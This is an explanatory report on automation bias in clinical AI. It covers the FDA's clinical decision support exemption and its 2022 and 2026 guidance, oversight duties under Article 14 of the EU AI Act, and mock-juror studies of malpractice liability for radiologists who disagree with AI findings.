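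None of these studies tested whether friction preserves skill. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practice without AI, which van de Sande and colleagues recommend, is enough to preserve it. After AI arrived, the endoscopists performed 47% of examinations with the software off, and detection fell in those examinations.

The value of preserving a skill also depends on how often physicians need it. Suppose unaided detection does fall by six percentage points and the software is unavailable for 20 of every 1,000 colonoscopies. About one more patient in 1,000 would leave with an undetected adenoma. Even if a 30-second step on every examination preserved the skill completely, it would take about seven hours to prevent one such miss. The case for the step would be much stronger if endoscopists who rely on AI also miss more of the polyps that the software fails to mark.

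## Rules that expect physicians to check the advice

Some laws on medical software assume that physicians will check the software's advice, but the trials suggest they often don't. In the United States, a developer can avoid device regulation partly by giving clinicians the means to check the advice. The European Union will require developers to help users stay aware of automation bias. Malpractice law gives physicians reasons to check the advice, but also reasons to agree with it.

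### The independent-review condition

Congress created the American exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and its text is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. Decision support for clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
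- it supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it enables the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", the intent being that they do not "rely primarily" on any of them when deciding about an individual patient.

These conditions concern what the software is intended to do, so a developer doesn't have to show that clinicians actually review its advice. Exempt software needs no clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, so the clinician's review partly replaces the regulator's.

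The government can withdraw the exemption from a software function if it finds that the function's use is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. In making that finding, it must consider, among other things, whether clinicians have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the advice. Evidence that clinicians rarely review that basis could presumably support such a finding, but the statute doesn't require anyone to collect it.

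The exemption doesn't cover most of the tools in the earlier trials. Mammograms, X-rays, tissue slides and photographs of skin are medical images, so software that analyses them remains a device however well it explains its output. The exemption matters for software that works from the written record, such as drug alerts and some language models.

### FDA's guidance of 2022 and 2026

In nonbinding guidance, FDA explains to developers how it interprets the four conditions. The consultancy Innolitics transcribed the September 2022 version in *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022). FDA replaced that version on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new one on January 29 as *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

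| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | More likely with a single output, and greater when time is short | Greater when time is short; no claim about single outputs |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the recommendation and independent-review conditions | Fail the independent-review condition |
| One specific recommendation | Fails the recommendation condition | Still fails it, but FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |

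In 2022, the FDA reasoned that a clinician who sees one answer is likely to accept it without considering other information. It therefore treated software that gave one diagnosis or treatment as directing the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. Fulmer and Paulsen (2022) explained in a presentation for the agency, *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*, that a list of options was acceptable, even a ranked one.

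The trials give little support to this preference for lists. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment did no better with a list of five diagnoses than with a single short answer. An early list did help general practitioners in England, but it was unranked, so that result is weak evidence about the ranked lists that FDA also accepted.

In 2026, FDA said that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for some software that gives a single recommendation, but it still considers such software a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, makes this point and adds that FDA has not defined how developers should decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate." Some summaries suggest a broader change. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026),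 another law firm's analysis, software with a single recommendation can now count as exempt.

That gap matters most when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool normally lists several diagnoses but may present only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable." If the tool mistakes heart failure for pneumonia and rates everything else as improbable, the physician sees only pneumonia in a case where they most need to see the alternatives.

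The revision changes FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions more than the result. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, confirm that FDA no longer considers urgency under the recommendation condition but still does under the one on independent review. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke may escape enforcement, while one that predicts such an event within 24 hours may not. A sepsis alarm also remains a device.

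Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that FDA's only citation on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper. More recent evidence on time pressure is mixed, as the countdown in the pathology experiment showed. FDA's simpler argument, that clinicians can't review the basis of a recommendation if they have no time to do so, doesn't depend on that evidence.

### An opportunity to review is not a review

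FDA recommends that developers satisfy the independent-review condition by identifying the intended patients and the information the software uses. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing data. A clinician who reads all this would be better able to judge the advice. FDA also says some developers may need usability tests. These tests can show that clinicians are able to find and understand the information, but they are less likely to show whether clinicians will still look for it after months of mostly correct advice.

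FDA includes drug interaction alerts among its examples of exempt software and recommends that they link directly to a trusted, current source. The alerts in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues had such a link, so the students could check the advice, but most did not catch the wrong alerts.

Suppose clinicians open the basis of a recommendation in a quarter of cases, and that doing so exposes half of the errors in those cases. They would catch one wrong recommendation in eight this way. The software would meet the legal condition even if they never opened the basis. The eye-tracking study in intensive care also suggested that opening it doesn't guarantee they will catch an error.

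The rule has a reasonable defence. Clinicians cannot review reasons the developer hides, so access is a necessary first step, and the FDA can judge a label much more easily than the habits of clinicians in thousands of hospitals. Medical textbooks can also mislead people who read them carelessly. But the rule's success depends on how clinicians behave after the sale. Usage logs could provide some evidence of that, especially if they recorded what clinicians did with advice that proved wrong.

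### Awareness under the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

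In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias it mentions, although others probably affect human oversight too.

For a mammography system, the provider is usually the company that develops it, and the hospital is the "deployer." The company can build safeguards into the software, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. It might warn radiologists that they tend to miss cancers the system has not marked, or hide the marks until the radiologist has recorded a first reading. Article 14 requires safeguards to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but doesn't prescribe either of these measures.

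The hospital has a separate duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias, which include the user's motivation and how work is organised, as well as the software's design. For example, the software company can warn a radiologist about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many mammograms that radiologist reads in an afternoon.

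Making physicians aware of automation bias may also achieve little, because training and instructions have a poor record of reducing it. A company could therefore meet the wording on awareness with a training module that changes few decisions. Regulators have a better argument for demanding more if they cite the broader duty to make oversight effective.

Enforcement would still be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Medicine has an advantage over many fields because a biopsy or later scan often reveals the right diagnosis, but a radiologist who agreed with a wrong prediction may have reached the same conclusion independently. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for complying with the Act refer to current research on automation bias. That could steer companies towards designs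 that researchers have tested, although results for those designs are mixed too.

The EU has moved the compliance deadline for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

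The rules could change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make the EU's medical-device rules the primary framework for AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs. If the EU adopts it, Article 14 may apply differently to these products.

### Why jurors favoured a first reading

Liability gives physicians a more personal reason to check. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 mock jurors considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan that an AI system had correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

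Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 53% after two.

If half of the jurors saw each version, the 95% margin of error on this 22-point difference is about 11 points either way. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Penn State says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after a single reading, but the figure calculated from the rounded percentages is about 41%.

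The result favors having radiologists read the image before they see the AI's output, because a radiologist who has recorded an independent judgement can show a jury that the software did not replace it. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something, and that each practice must weigh the two. Some hospitals bought AI partly to reduce the number of readings, and fear of lawsuits might keep them from dropping the extra one.

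However, the two versions differ in the number of readings as well as their order. Jurors may have valued the extra effort and cared little about when the radiologist saw the AI's result. A third version, with two readings after the AI's flag, could separate these explanations.

The jurors' preference also may not match what is safest for patients. In both versions the radiologist rejected a correct warning, and the experiments on human-first designs suggested that committing to an answer first can make that error more likely.

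### The penalty for disagreeing

Even when the radiologist did two readings, more than half of the jurors found a breach. An earlier study by the same group shows that the AI's opinion matters. Its mock jurors, in groups of 652 and 682, read about a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the AI had also missed it, half did, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The radiologist made the same mistake in both cases, but the AI missing the bleed too lowered the share of unfavourable verdicts by about 23 points. For a missed lung cancer,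 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it.

Agreeing with the AI is the safer legal choice for a radiologist, whatever the AI reports. A radiologist who wrongly agrees that there is nothing to report can cite the software's result in their defence, while one who wrongly dismisses a flagged finding has ignored a warning. A record of a first reading helps show independent judgement, but it also documents any disagreement with the AI.

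Suppose a radiologist believes that 100 flags are false and is right about 98 of them. If the radiologist dismisses them all, two patients will have missed abnormalities and could sue. Ordering another scan for all 100 patients removes most of that risk, but 98 of the scans are unnecessary, and those are unlikely to lead to lawsuits. The extra scans may be worthwhile for a possible brain bleed, but for a less dangerous finding, the expense and anxiety for patients may outweigh the harm prevented. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein is concerned about such defensive medicine.

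Telling jurors how often the AI errs can reduce the penalty. Brown University reports that when both the AI and the radiologist had missed a bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they were told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its negative results that are wrong. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were also less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

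These are individual judgements of invented cases, whereas a real jury would hear witnesses and deliberate. Bettelheim notes that few established precedents exist for how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. Even so, physicians may act on what they expect a jury to think.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws would reduce the pressure to follow the AI, but depending on their terms, they could also weaken the incentive to read the scan independently. The association also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure would help physicians defend a reasonable disagreement with the AI without removing that incentive, and it could also help them decide which flags to check again.
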